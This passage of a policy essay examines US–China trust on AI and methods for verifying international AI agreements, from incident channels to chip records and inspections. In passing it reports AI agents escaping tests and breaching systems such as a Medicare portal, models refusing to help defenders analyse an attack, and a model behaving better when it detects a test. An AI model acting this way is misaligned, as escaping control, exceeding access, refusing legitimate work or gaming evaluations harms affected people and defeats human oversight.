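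A state caught lying may not return to compliance, even when inspectors are in place. In 1992 the IAEA's analysis of North Korean samples contradicted the country's declaration about how much plutonium it had produced. When the agency asked to inspect two more sites the next year, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

AI resembles both precedents in some ways. The largest data centres are conspicuous, like uranium plants, but AI research is easier to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) judges this research harder to detect than its historical analogues, because only two of its inputs, chips and data centres, have a notable physical footprint, and it needs relatively few chips. The leading AI powers, the United States and China, are permanent members of the Security Council. If one of their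 companies misled the world, no other country could impose inspections on them as the victors did on Iraq.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

President Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed at their September 2026 summit in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents. Both governments announced the channel in written statements, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). The governments did not explain which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other, as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted.

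The channel is meant to keep one country from mistaking an accident in the other for an attack, which is a narrower problem than the one the assurance game describes. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) summarises Christopher LaRoche's warning that such a mistake could happen because the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond.

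Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. A quick message from Washington explaining the accident could stop China from retaliating. But a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message, so Chinese officials would want evidence they could check, such as the agent's logs, which only the company would have.

The US government also can't pass on information it doesn't have. If the Medicare portal that an OpenAI agent breached had been Chinese instead of Australian, the channel would have helped only if OpenAI had told federal officials or they had discovered the breach themselves, and no federal AI safety law would have required OpenAI to tell them.

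Similar channels have failed when relations were tense. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. China also did not use a separate defence telephone link during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon. That link requires 48 hours' notice for a call. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet the same day the company restarted its hacking tests in July, so two days' notice could be far too long.

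Other arrangements have lasted, such as the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the US and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend learning from this agreement. They argue that such dialogues survive when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides find them useful. Regular meetings would also let each side check what the other said last time against what has since become known.

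The US and Chinese governments plan to discuss accidents, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that they also expected to exchange best practices for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This exchange could help each government understand what a foreign developer means when it says it has tested a model for hacking ability, but it would not establish that the developer had run the test.

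Ten days later, after the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying this had "nothing to do with competition". He did not explain how either country would check that the other was complying. A general could truthfully report that an officer had approved a strike even if the officer had only pressed a button when the software recommended it.

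### Whether companies' conduct has changed trust between states

Little direct evidence shows that misleading company statements have damaged cooperation between states. There is no well-documented case of a government rejecting or leaving an AI agreement because a foreign developer made a false statement about safety. Officials have cited companies' conduct when discussing other countries, but mostly to complain about copying or hacking.

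The clearest example is a joint warning by the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.AI and three other Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. The agencies alleged that the companies had used proxies to get around American developers' restrictions, "likely with Chinese government awareness". That last claim extended the complaint from the companies to the Chinese state.

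Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the specific reports but urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations", according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026). Just over two weeks later, the two countries agreed to set up the incident channel. The accusation evidently did not prevent a limited agreement, though it might make a more ambitious one harder to reach.

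In the November interview, Bessent also cited Chinese AI as a reason to compete, saying that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. That argument concerns what the models do rather than whether their developers told the truth. In September, Trump gave a different reason for limiting cooperation with China: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading". Even a perfectly reliable Chinese assurance might not have persuaded him to give up that lead.

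Some people see companies' failures as a reason for states to cooperate. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, cited the Hugging Face attack as the kind of international incident that calls for global rules. In China, experts who spoke to Global Times, a state-run newspaper, used the attack to argue for openness and cooperation. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had analysed the attack with a model from Zhipu AI because leading American models could not tell a defender from an attacker and declined to help.

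Zhipu AI, also known as Z.AI, is one of the six companies that the American agencies accused in September. Within two months, its conduct had been used to argue both for and against trusting Chinese AI. Governments and newspapers may be choosing whichever examples suit policies they already favour. If so, a misleading statement would change their arguments more than their actions.

There is somewhat better evidence that distrust weakens safety rules even when nobody has lied. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) observes that lawmakers in both the United States and China appeared to be retreating from stricter proposals because each country feared falling behind the other. This is consistent with the assurance game, but also with each country simply wanting to win.

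### The call for a global framework

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by "independent and credible oversight", according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

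Guterres made his proposal at an AI safety summit in Barbados, where he also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His proposal goes further than the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call, which leave companies to judge much of their own conduct. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips for countries with little computing power. These could help more governments test models themselves, if developers gave them access.

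The prospects for a framework look poor. An AFP report in The Express Tribune called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete. Guterres leaves office at the end of the year, so he can only advise his successor to continue.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, European campaigners pointed out that the most demanding duties in the EU's AI Act rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to support an international Technology Stability Board that Canada has proposed. If the EU learned to check such claims for its own purposes, other countries could use its findings even without a treaty.

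### Checking without taking a company's word

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements concentrate on computing power, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips for months. Yonadav Shavit set out an early proposal of this kind in the 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The developer would later hand over a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of it to check whether the results matched the fingerprints. Governments would also track who owned the chips, so that nobody could secretly collect enough to train a large model.

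*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, sorts verification methods by how much cooperation they need. A state can use satellites to look for hidden data centres without its rival's consent, but it needs permission to inspect a data centre. Reports generated by the chips themselves may require changes to the hardware.

Baker and colleagues explain how such methods could fit together. Suppose two states agree that developers must test every large model for its ability to help make weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely. An inspector would need to establish four things:

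- The model that the developer presents really is the one it trained and uses.
- The model passes the required tests.
- The developer's known data centres did no other large-scale AI work.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre.

A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation of any of the first three but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state will build a hidden data centre. Iraq exploited the same weakness, because inspectors there were good at checking what it had declared but poor at finding anything undeclared.

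| Method | What it could confirm | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Records made by the chips | Which models, code and data the chips used | Whether someone had tampered with the chips, and what other chips were doing |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether data traffic and power use match the declared work | With power sensors, jobs small enough to fall within the margin of error |
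| Inspections | Whether the declared chips are on site | What the chips did between visits |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and concealed test results | Anything known only to people who stay loyal or lie well |
| National intelligence | Signs of hidden sites, such as unusual chip rentals | Proof that other states can check |

Inspections are the most widely favoured method. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which let a state demand a visit to a site it suspects. Only four include verification built into the chips.

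*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one, comparing their serial numbers with a company's inventory and its reports to the American export authorities. Suppose a company says it has 100,000 chips in a building but has secretly moved 1,000 elsewhere. An inspector who tried to find 300 chips chosen at random from the company's list would have about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one was missing. The inspection would not reveal where the missing chips had gone or what the others had been computing.

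Whistleblowers can reveal things that leave no trace in hardware, such as an order to bury a bad test result. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but not certain to work, because a small and loyal team may keep a secret. If each of 200 people on a secret project independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 87%. For a team of ten, it would be about 10%. Employees would also need protection from their own government, which might have ordered the secrecy.

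Baker and colleagues' methods would leave many of the company statements that governments rely on unverified. They do not necessarily cover a company's general cybersecurity or ownership structure. Chip records could help show that OpenAI had run a particular test, but not that its nonprofit's safety committee would be willing to stop a release, or that the test was reliable. If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, inspectors could verify every step of the procedure and still reach the wrong conclusion about the model.

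Small-scale use is another gap in verification. Baker and colleagues focus on projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary users. But AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that a single attack can cost very little, so states could verify how a company trained such a model and still miss an attack carried out with it.

### Objections about secrecy, cost and readiness

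The hardest objection to overcome may be that inspections could expose secrets. An inspector who can confirm how a company trained its model might also be able to steal the model or the method. American officials who accuse Chinese companies of copying American models are unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors into American data centres. The United States rejected the draft protocol on biological weapons partly because of similar concerns.

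Engineers are trying to design checks that reveal whether a declaration is true and little else. For example, two states could jointly secure a small computer cluster and use it to rerun part of a company's work. The cluster would report only whether the results matched, and the model would never leave the building. But each side would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data going in and out of a cluster without a processor that both sides have to trust. Such a record gives inspectors raw evidence of what the chips were doing, but they would still need other tools to decide whether the work broke the rules.

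Verification could also give too much power to whoever runs it. Someone who controls a device that can shut down chips after a violation could use it for political reasons. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, and limiting monitoring to very large projects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* argues that inspection bodies would probably need to be international, since national ones might be too lenient with their own companies and foreign ones might overreach.

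*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that states could begin physical inspections now, but that these need a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Some monitoring devices could be fitted to existing chips, while stronger versions might require new hardware. The expense of verification has to be weighed against the harm from distrust. In the assurance game, each state gets 4 from joint restraint and 2 from joint racing, so verification is worth up to 2 to each state if joint restraint depends on it. An inspector's salary is small next to the billions of dollars that a frontier project costs, though delays to the project could be much more expensive.

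Verification technology is not ready for states that are determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around chip-based methods and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress on them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) acknowledge that many of the ideal methods are not yet feasible, but argue that more access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors who can enter a data centre and question its engineers have less need for tamper-proof chips.

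This reply depends on governments granting the access, and rivals who distrust each other are the least likely to grant it. The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol six years after the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme, even though the agency already had inspectors. Guterres asked for an AI framework within a year. Any agreement reached that quickly would have to rely mainly on inspections, interviews and whistleblowers, and leave the chip-based methods for later.
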